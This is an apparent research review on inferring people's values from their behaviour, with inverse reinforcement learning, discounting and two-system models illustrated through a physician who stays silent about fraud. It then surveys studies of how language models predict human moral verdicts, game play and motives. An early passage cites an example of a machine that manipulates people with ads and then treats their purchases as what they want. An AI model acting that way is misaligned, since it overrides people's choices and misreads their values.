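Imagine two physicians at a hospital where every report carries the author's name. One thinks loyalty forbids reporting a colleague, while the other thinks she ought to report but is always too afraid. Throughout their careers, both keep quiet about every fraud they discover. An observer that expects people to act on their values is more likely to conclude that both think reporting is wrong, because that explanation involves no failure to act on those values.

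If only the frightened physician uses an anonymous reporting line, the observer will conclude that she agreed with the rule all along. This inference assumes that her values are the same whether or not a report carries a name. That is usually reasonable, but she may believe that open accusations destroy trust in a department and discreet ones do not, in which case she acted on her values both times.

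Coercion and manipulation raise the same difficulty. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a machine shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. But people would also buy the product if the advertisements had overridden their planner without changing their values. A machine that never considers this second explanation could treat its own manipulation as evidence of what people want.

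### When the observer knows how the agent chooses

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the planner and only has to infer the values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly under the softmax model. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's probability. An agent with this reward function values each act for its own sake. The function predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly in the situations the observer has seen, but it can fail when the same acts have different consequences.

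Economists often deal with this by assuming a value for one action in every situation, such as zero for doing nothing. If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly and get the values wrong. An observer that set silence at zero would misjudge the loyal physician, who thinks silence is worth something. A better remedy is to watch the same person in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different effects. This identifies her rewards up to a constant, if her values and her way of choosing stay the same.

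Some planners reveal less than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an observer knows only that a learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, the observer can recover at most the learner's best action, not how much better it is than the rest. An observer could learn in this way that a physician prefers reporting, but not how much fear it would take to stop her. Beliefs are also hard to recover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how an AI agent's internal model of the world can remain partly hidden from someone who sees only its behaviour.

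A known bias can sometimes make it easier to infer what an agent values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Impatience is less helpful for separating different values from failure to act on them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. This happens under every form of discounting except exponential discounting, where each further day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. In the paper's example, someone receives a reward of $-1$ for buying a gym membership, $-16$ for then exercising, and $30$ for the benefit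 that follows. With hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, but after she has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$.

A naive agent buys the gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, so it never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same values and the same discounting.

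Suppose the observer knows that an agent is naive, knows exactly how she discounts and has unlimited data from one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any environment of bounded length and whatever her true values are, other values would produce the same behaviour but make a different course of action best under consistent discounting. The only exception is when her discounting and consistent discounting agree about a one-step delay.

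The physician who kept putting off her report expected 10 points of distress today and 16 points of relief tomorrow. She counted tomorrow's relief at half its value, so reporting was worth $-2$ to her. Suppose that she has only one chance to report, and that a second physician discounts in the same way but would feel only 2 points of distress and no relief. Reporting is also worth $-2$ to the second physician, so if their choices are equally noisy, both stay silent equally often. Without discounting, however, the first physician would gain 6 points by reporting and the second would lose 2. By that standard, only the first fails to do what is best for her when she stays silent.

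Another environment can help here, because Skalse and Abate's result concerns one environment at a time. Suppose the hospital asks both physicians to authorise a report that will go out in thirty days and that they cannot withdraw. The first physician now values the report at $-10/31 + 16/32$, or about 0.18, so she would tend to agree. The second values it at $-2/31$, or about $-0.06$, so she would tend to refuse. The test works only if the observer is right about how they discount, and if a month's delay changes nothing else about the report.

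### Two systems, one set of true values

Impatience is one way to model inner conflict. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead gives the agent two sets of values. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. System 1 scores a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while System 2 scores the donut at $-1$ and the smoothie at 1. System 2 decides, but incurs a *control cost* when it overrules System 1.

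If the control cost is 3 for each point that System 1 loses, kale scores $1 - 3 = -2$ and the donut scores $-1$, so the agent eats the donut. When she orders tomorrow's snack, System 1's loss matters less because System 1 discounts the future more steeply than System 2 does. With Peysakhovich's discount rates of 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, kale scores about $-0.81$ and the donut $-0.99$, so she orders kale.

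Peysakhovich placed agents like this on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, using a higher control cost, and generated 50 noisy routes from every starting square. Agents that started next to the donut ate it, and those that started far enough away walked around it to reach the kale. The standard method, which assumes one set of values, inferred that the agents liked donuts, because under that assumption nothing else could explain why any of them ate one. An assistant relying on that inference might offer donuts to someone on a diet.

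A two-system model correctly inferred that only System 1 liked donuts. In one version of the model, System 1 does not foresee that System 2 will overrule it later. But when Peysakhovich fitted this version to agents whose System 1 did foresee it, the model got their preferences wrong. The version with foresight still ranked preferences correctly when fitted to agents whose System 1 lacked it.

The method also assumes that System 2 holds the agent's true values. This is sensible for dieters, and probably for the physician who is afraid. But suppose a physician's teachers convinced her that she owes colleagues silence, and she reports one out of pity for the patients. The method would count her as failing to act on her values, though nothing in her conduct shows that their lesson is more truly hers than the pity.

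### Wrong models that predict well

In practice, an observer has to choose a model of the agent, and every model leaves something out. Researchers say that a model is *misspecified* when the true process is not among the possibilities it allows. In a 2017 essay on the subject, Steinhardt and Evans describe three common errors about an agent:

- **Her options.** An observer that thinks she could have done something she could not may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it.
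- **Her information.** Someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to enjoy resetting it.
- **Her long-term plans.** Someone may spend 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal she reaches on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could do worse if it gets the details slightly wrong.

They also simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last one. After six days, a model that allowed only for random error gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it, the model attributed the whole delay to noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care. A physician who keeps meaning to report could be misread in the same way,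 and the misreading would go uncorrected if the chance to report passed before she acted.

Better prediction does not always solve the problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case than the smoker who wishes to quit. Bob would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would think badly of an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments, because of what they know about addiction. That knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

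### Learning the planner from data

Since any particular assumption about biases may be wrong, an observer could try to learn the planner along with the values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents moving around small grids. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about risk. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then used it to infer their values. They scored the inferred values by the share of the possible reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing them.

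Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone cannot exclude an agent with reversed values who always does the worst thing by those values, so they tried two further assumptions. One was that the agent is close to optimal, which they implemented by first training the network on optimal agents. The other was that the observer already knows what the agent values in some of the tasks.

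Learning the planner from tasks with known values earned 90 percent of the possible reward on average, and starting from the assumption that the agent plans near-optimally earned 86 percent. Networks trained to assume perfect choice earned 67 percent, and those trained to assume random error earned 80 percent. Because the network planned imprecisely, the one that learned from known values earned only 87 percent for optimal agents, compared with 98 percent for an exact planning calculation. The exact calculation also did better with every biased agent that had no random noise, but much worse with most of the noisy ones.

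The network trained without assuming that agents were near-optimal was the best at predicting what they would do after the researchers moved the walls. For optimal agents, it was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the same method with the assumption. But acting on the values it inferred earned less than 3 percent of the possible reward, so it had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

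All three assumptions could fail in ethics. A surgeon who stays calm in an emergency may be terrified of a disciplinary board, so how she plans in one task may be a poor guide to how she plans in another. If we assume that people act near-optimally, we will mistake chronic weakness for different values, because the more reliably someone gives in, the more she seems to value giving in. Knowing her values in some tasks would help most. This is realistic for professional tennis players, since researchers can assume they want to win. In ethics it is harder to find a case where everyone agrees what a person values, and her courage in that case may not carry over to a case involving fraud.

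### Speech, regret and self-binding

Asking someone why she stayed silent does not by itself settle the question, because a policy covers what she would say as well as what she would do, so the theorem applies to her answers too. If she says that she should have reported, this is evidence of weakness rather than disagreement only if she is sincere and knows her own values. A dissenter facing a disciplinary board has good reason to say she agrees with the official rule. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases.

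A physician's regret about staying silent is better evidence that she failed to act on her values when she has nothing to gain by showing it. Using regret as evidence also assumes that she regrets the choice and not its consequences. A loyal physician who loses her licence over her silence will probably wish she had spoken, even if she still thinks silence was right. Her regret would be more convincing if nobody had discovered her silence.

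Self-binding may be the strongest of these signs, because people sometimes pay for it. Peysakhovich points out that people pay personal trainers to force them out of bed, which makes no sense for someone who could simply follow her own plan. A physician who secretly hands the invoices to a friend is harder to mistake for a dissenter than one who publicly asks for a stricter rule, which would also bind other people. But self-binding is evidence that someone fails to act on her values only if her plans reflect her real values. A loyal physician could ask never to see the billing records so that pity for the patients would not tempt her to report, yet that pity may reflect her real values.

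Steinhardt and Evans also mention the possibility of trusting the choices people make after long reflection or expert advice. This assumes that thinking brings people closer to their values, but a frightened person with plenty of time may use it to talk herself out of reporting.

Any of these assumptions can fail, but they can fail for different reasons, so several signs together are much better evidence than one. If the physician regrets her silence in private, gives something up to commit herself to reporting, and reports once it is safe, an observer that still calls her a dissenter needs a separate explanation for each sign. The theorem allows this combination of explanations, but an observer with ordinary assumptions about people should give it a low probability.

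If the observed agent is a program, the observer may be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, whose opponent bets as if he had a stronger one. She stays in. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that she will. Her values are opposite in the two cases, but her action is the same. The observer could see the difference in code, because one program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is high, while the other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and stays in if it is low. This assumes that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out what each part represents before reading her values from it.

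## How well do language models predict other people's moral judgments and choices?

An observer needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from their behaviour alone. Language models may have absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, so an observer could describe the silent physician to a model and ask about her, without anyone specifying a reward function or a planner. But predicting whether she thinks she ought to report, predicting whether she will, and judging whether she should are separate tasks. A model that predicted her silence but not her moral views could not distinguish silence out of fear from silence out of loyalty.

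The wording of the question also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes adapting a model's answers to its user, having it play a character, and asking it to forecast how someone would answer. Only forecasting is strictly prediction. Researchers often have a model play a person or give its own verdict, then compare its answers with people's. A model that does badly on such a comparison might still forecast people's answers well if asked to.

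### Verdicts on real dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote the posts and dropped any that a language model could still trace to the forum, so that the models would have to judge the case and not remember it. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, each with a written reason. They put each dilemma to ten models as many times as there were human verdicts on it, and measured the gap

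$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{people}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable}) \right|$$

The average gap was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.22 for a panel that mixed all ten models. The gap was small when more than 90 percent of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, it was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the panel, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

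The average gap is of limited use because very different models can have the same one. The dilemmas are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent agreement, so a model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by about 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 percent do, for an average of roughly 0.25 (25 points). A model that split its answers evenly on every dilemma would also average about 0.25. The pattern across levels of agreement is better evidence, and it suggests that the models usually identify the majority view but don't reproduce the dissent.

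The models may still have information about the dissent. The standard prompt told each model to be an impartial evaluator and give its own verdict. A person sure of her view would also give the same verdict every time, even if she knew that others disagreed. The study therefore mainly measures the models' own verdicts.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values. The ten most common made up 81.6 percent of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2 percent of those that people mentioned. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

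To widen the range, Russo and colleagues had the models judge by values that people had cited. They counted how often people mentioned each value overall, which gave a distribution $G_0$. For each topic $t$ they then drew a distribution that could differ moderately from the overall one:

$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of proportions, and a larger $\alpha$ would keep each topic closer to the overall pattern. For each human verdict, the researchers drew a profile from the topic's distribution, such as three values with weights that add up to one, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, which they reported as a 64.3 percent improvement, and from 31 points to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations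 theory, an account of moral intuitions, brought no improvement.

An 8-point gap is much better than either simple strategy could achieve. But the profiles came from reasons in the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for people whose reasons it had never seen. The profiles also describe topics rather than individual people. An observer could therefore use the method to estimate how many physicians put loyalty first, but not to find out whether this physician does. The estimate could serve as a starting probability for Bayes' rule.

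Loyalty is also where models' own moral judgments seem to differ most from people's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of conduct in 116 short scenes and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The scenes cover violations of six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) and breaches of mere social convention. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On average, models judged disloyalty less harshly than people did and, to a lesser extent, were also more lenient about offences against authority and sanctity. They judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly.

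For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions and one human sample, and the newest models in the test date from spring 2025. One possible explanation, Kirgis suggests, is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and companies train their models to be honest.

### Predicting one person's view

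A model can match a group's average and still be wrong about individual members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that models given a person's demographic profile tend to rely on a prototype of the group. Replacing the profile with a conversation with the person partly restored the variety in answers for three of four models in a test on 80 real conversations.

Even a detailed record of someone's answers may improve predictions only slightly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how well models predict a person's answers to new questions. Models given a detailed record of that person's earlier answers scored 0.748, while models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629, because the measure gives credit for near misses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality, warns that a low average error can come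 from guessing what people in general are like.

People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anyone could predict them. Some researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans on which a model's accuracy was about 0.72 before this adjustment and 0.88 after it. Those figures imply that people matched their earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

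Individuals are still hard for newer models to predict. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to predict a person's answer to a personality question with five options, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The best model was right 32.4 percent of the time when given only the person's demographics, and 49.0 percent when also given their answers to the other 49 questions in the test. The extra answers helped, probably because many of the other questions concerned the same trait.

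Fewer studies test how well models predict individual moral views. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four small open models matched the human choice between 54 and 58 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Extra training on human decisions raised this to between 69 and 77 percent, but a decision tree, a simple program that checks the patients' traits in sequence, reached 78 percent on the same data. Showing a model examples of one person's past choices was not enough to recover that person's preferences. Even after training, the models missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people were undecided.

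*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports more encouraging results. A language model turned examples of a person's ratings into a short description of that person's values. The descriptions kept at least 70 percent of the useful information in the examples and contained more information about the person than demographics did. An observer guessing the physician's view would probably do better with a few of her past opinions about colleagues than with her age and nationality. Researchers could check this for moral verdicts with the data from *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), which used 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 members of the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues drew on.

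### When the wrongdoer is a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models whether it is right to report a crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. With variations in wording, this came to 1,296 prompts, which the researchers ran three times on each of six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

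| Question to the model | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | about 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | above 0.9 |

The models predicted that people would be less likely to report someone close to them, and more likely to report a serious crime. The models' own moral verdicts hardly depended on the relationship, and their own decisions followed those verdicts. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who breaks into a house and takes the valuables, but that people don't do so. The models mentioned loyalty far more when explaining their predictions about people than in their moral verdicts. So although models tend to judge disloyalty leniently, they seem to expect loyalty to influence people.

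The 0.5 is a share of prompts, not an estimate of how many people report. A model that put the reporting rate at 60 percent in every scenario might answer "yes" every time and score 1. The figure therefore reflects how the models' estimates vary with the situation more than the estimates themselves.

It is also unclear whether the predictions are right. Their direction is plausible, since earlier research likewise found that bystanders report serious crimes more often and offenders close to them less often. The researchers asked four people whether the crime *should* be reported in 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions correlated strongly with their answers (rank correlations above 0.9). But this did not test whether the models predict what people actually do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* acknowledges that it cannot measure how closely the predictions match real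 behaviour.

Four people's judgments of what should happen may instead rise and fall with a model's forecasts of what does happen because some witnesses who protect a friend believe they are right to. Four people are too few to establish this. Nobody asked the models what the witness would think right, so their answers don't show whether they would distinguish her view from her conduct. In the burglary example, o3-mini wrote that many people are torn between their obligation and their friend, which sounds more like weakness of will than moral disagreement. To find out which of these a model predicts, one would have to ask it separately about the witness's view and her conduct.

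A model's own verdict would be a poor guide to other people's judgments in cases like these. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one detail by stressing the good consequences, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family. They tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

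People became 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule for someone close, 10.5 points more willing when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points more willing when the text stressed the consequences, whereas most models responded most strongly to the consequences. GPT-4o mini matched people's preference in 65 percent of the original cases, but when the victims became family, its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28. A model that agrees with people on ordinary cases could therefore still give the wrong answer when a friend or relative is involved.

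### Gambles and strategic games

The best-known evidence that language models misjudge human choices comes from *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which used 9,831 choices between two gambles and data on the share of participants who picked each option. A typical choice might be between \$5 for certain and a 60 percent chance of \$10. The second option has the higher expected value, \$6, but many people would take the \$5.

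Researchers asked five models to predict what a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. Without the reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to human choices than its predictions about humans were.

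GPT-4o's predictions still correlated with people's choices at 0.61, compared with 0.48 for always predicting that people will choose the option with the higher expected value. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In a more recent test, *BehaviorBench*, Huang and colleagues used economic games. In one task, they repeatedly asked each model for its first move in nine game roles and compared the spread of its moves with that of thousands of human players. One game measures attitudes to risk. In its usual version, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of the opened boxes holds a bomb. Eleven of the fourteen general-purpose models had exactly the same error in this game, 17.7 points on a scale of 100. This suggests that they all gave the same number nearly every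 time, probably 50, which maximises expected winnings.

Another game, the beauty contest, depends on predicting other people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players were perfectly rational and expected the others to be too, they would all pick 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so someone who expects perfect rationality loses. GPT-5.4 and one version of GPT-5.6 both had an error of 35.5 points in their first moves, the largest of any model. They would have this error if they always picked 0 and people picked 35.5 on average.

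In a separate test, models played the beauty contest against records of human players and could see the averages from earlier rounds. The best models won 17 percent of their games. A player in a group of six would win about that often by luck, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the group size. But GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, was among the best, while GPT-5.4 won only 8 percent, so stronger reasoning evidently does not guarantee better predictions of other people's choices.

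The results were very different when Huang and colleagues asked the models to describe how a whole population would play. The table gives the average distance between each model's distribution of moves and people's, on a scale of 100. Chance variation among people would produce a distance of about 2.

| Model | From the model's own repeated moves | From its description of the population |
|---|---|---|
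| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Centaur, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments, is the exception. The general-purpose models contain much more information about how people play than their own moves reflect. The same may be true of the Reddit dilemmas, where the models gave their own verdicts. It is probably better for an observer to ask a general-purpose model "What share of people would do this?" than to have it act out one person many times.

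A model can describe a population well and still predict individuals poorly. Given a person's earlier moves in a game, the best model's prediction of the next move was off by 17.7 points on average. Huang and colleagues further trained two open models on human behaviour, which improved the models' match with the population by 46 to 63 percent but their predictions of individuals by only 4 to 12 percent.

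Many other studies look only at how models play games themselves. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of mostly older models and found that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found the pattern its title describes among 25 models in 38 games.

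Models don't always play better or more rationally than people. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields. People won more often than the models because the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), some models settled on the same solution as a partner in only 17 to 33 percent of pairings, compared with about half for people.

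Models' shopping choices are not strictly rational either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the text presented it as a treat rather than a routine purchase. This framing sways people in the same direction. Theory predicts that it does so by making people both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but it had both effects on models in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording. A model can therefore make a humanlike choice for different reasons than a person would, so it is risky to infer how well a model understands people from its own choices.

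### From gambles to morals

Expected value is a clear standard of rationality for gambles. For moral choices, the nearest equivalent of overestimating people's rationality would be to assume that they always do what they think is right. An observer that assumed this would never predict weakness of will.

The models in the relational dilemmas don't seem to assume that people do what they believe is right, at least not in a simple form. They judged that reporting was right in nearly every scenario but often predicted that people would not report. They could still be making that assumption if they thought many witnesses disagreed with them about what is right. This is possible, since the researchers didn't ask the models what the witnesses believed was right.

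The difference between predicting people and acting in their place does seem to hold across studies. In one of the studies that Teo reviews, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other, and people cooperated in 37 percent. Excess rationality in the economist's sense doesn't explain this gap, because a rational player would betray. Models might instead tend towards an idealised answer, such as maximising expected value in a gamble, cooperating in a dilemma or reporting fraud. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* suggests that training after the initial learning from text may contribute to this tendency. The shopping experiment is a reason not to apply this description too broadly.

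If so, a company that tested a new reporting policy by having a language model play the physician would probably overestimate how many physicians would report. If it asked the model for a forecast instead, the estimate could be too high or too low. It might be too low because people write more about painful betrayals than about reports that went smoothly. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think is right, see what the same people do when a case arises, and compare both with a model's forecasts.

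Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They asked how strongly each of 47 choices among sets of objects showed what the person wanted. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. If this holds for moral choices, a model may infer from the frightened physician's silence that she prefers to stay silent, as an observer with a simple Bayesian model of choice would. People who checked the model's answer might then see nothing wrong with it. But choosing among objects involves no duty or fear, so the experiment cannot show how a model would explain her silence.

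## Do language models read motives as people do?

In two studies from autumn 2026, researchers asked language models why a physician might have kept quiet about a fraud or reported it, and compared the answers with people's.

In Wu and Dreher's version of the case, Dr Schmitt sends the false bills and Dr Bauer finds out about them. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. Each respondent read one of these four versions and rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed with twelve statements about what Dr Bauer wanted. The statements cover four motives:

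- **Duty:** to do the right thing or follow a moral obligation.
- **Concern for others:** to help, support or assist others.
- **Self-interest:** to gain an advantage or pursue their own interests.
- **Intent to harm:** to harm or humiliate others, or make them look bad.

Respondents also rated Dr Bauer on sixteen traits, such as honesty and loyalty, which together measure moral character.

The human answers came from an earlier psychology study. One group of 125 people read a wording in which the fraud had just happened in their own team, and another group of 742 read one in which they had heard about it later. Wu and Dreher gave both wordings to five older models. Each model answered 200 times for every version of the story, posing as members of the German public of different ages and genders, some of them students.

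### The same ranking of character, different motives

Like people, most of the models rated a physician who reported the fraud above one who stayed silent, and they generally gave the best ratings to reports to the hospital or the authorities. Across the four versions, the models' character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller group and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger. But a correlation over only four averages can be high even when the ratings differ in important ways. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same, while people gave them 2.70 and 3.38.

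The models differed more from people in the motives they attributed. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the physician reported the fraud by any route instead of staying silent. The human figures are for the smaller group.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
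| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Every model rated a physician who reported as more concerned for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while people's ratings did not change. Because only 125 people took part, the true change in human ratings could be as large as half a point in either direction, but the larger group's ratings also hardly changed.

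People may have seen no more concern for others in a physician who exposed a fraud than in one who stayed silent because the statements don't specify whom Dr Bauer wanted to help. Dungan and colleagues define loyalty as concern for the well-being of one's own group, and fairness as concern for people beyond it. By those definitions, a physician who protects her colleague and one who protects the insurer's customers both want to help others. Wu and Dreher didn't test this explanation, and it fits some models better than others. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b rated the silent physician's concern for others much lower than people did. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it about the same as people did, and differed from them mainly in their ratings of the physicians who reported.

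People also suspected more malice in physicians who went to the newspaper, rating their intent to harm at 3.68 on average, compared with 2.06 for those who stayed silent. They tended to give a lower character rating to physicians they thought malicious, but only by about 0.14 points for each extra point of intent to harm. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

The models also gave less varied answers. Depending on the model, between 45 and 71 percent of responses gave the maximum rating to all three statements about duty. People in the larger group rated duty about a third of a point lower than those in the smaller one, but the models' ratings changed by less than a tenth of a point when Wu and Dreher gave them the matching story and respondent profiles. The two groups of people differed in age and recruitment as well as in what they read, so the cause of the difference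 between them is unknown.

### Five readings of the same silence

The average ratings for the silent physician bear most directly on whether a model would see disagreement or weakness in her. These are for the wording that the smaller group read:

| | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.37 | 3.24 | 3.80 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.98 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 1.38 |
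| GPT-4o | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.73 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 2.96 | 4.78 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.88 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.74 | 1.75 | 4.64 | 1.84 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the same few sentences about the silent physician. Llama agreed that she wanted to do the right thing, a description that fits someone who puts loyalty first. Gemini strongly disagreed and attributed her silence to self-interest. An observer built on Llama would therefore tend to infer moral disagreement where one built on Gemini would infer selfishness.

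A low rating for duty and a high rating for self-interest could describe either the frightened physician or the indifferent one. None of the twelve statements covers whether Dr Bauer was afraid or believed that reporting was right. "Gain an advantage" is also a poor description of someone trying to keep her job. So even a model that matched people on every rating might be unable to recognise weakness of will.

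### Is the malice missing or hidden?

A model could give low ratings for malice because it infers little malice in the case. It could also infer malice but not report it, perhaps because it was trained not to accuse people who expose fraud. High ratings for duty and concern are ambiguous in the same way. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining the internal workings of Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google.

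As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that looks for information in these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights using texts that they know have or lack a feature, so that the total is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. If the formula also works on new texts, the activations contain information about that feature.

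Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events. In one of them, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The text has four versions that differ only in Tom's reason, so a probe can't identify the motive from the action. Tom believes people should respect the rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to cause trouble after an argument about noise. When three volunteers judged the motives in these texts, 98 percent of their judgments matched the intended motive.

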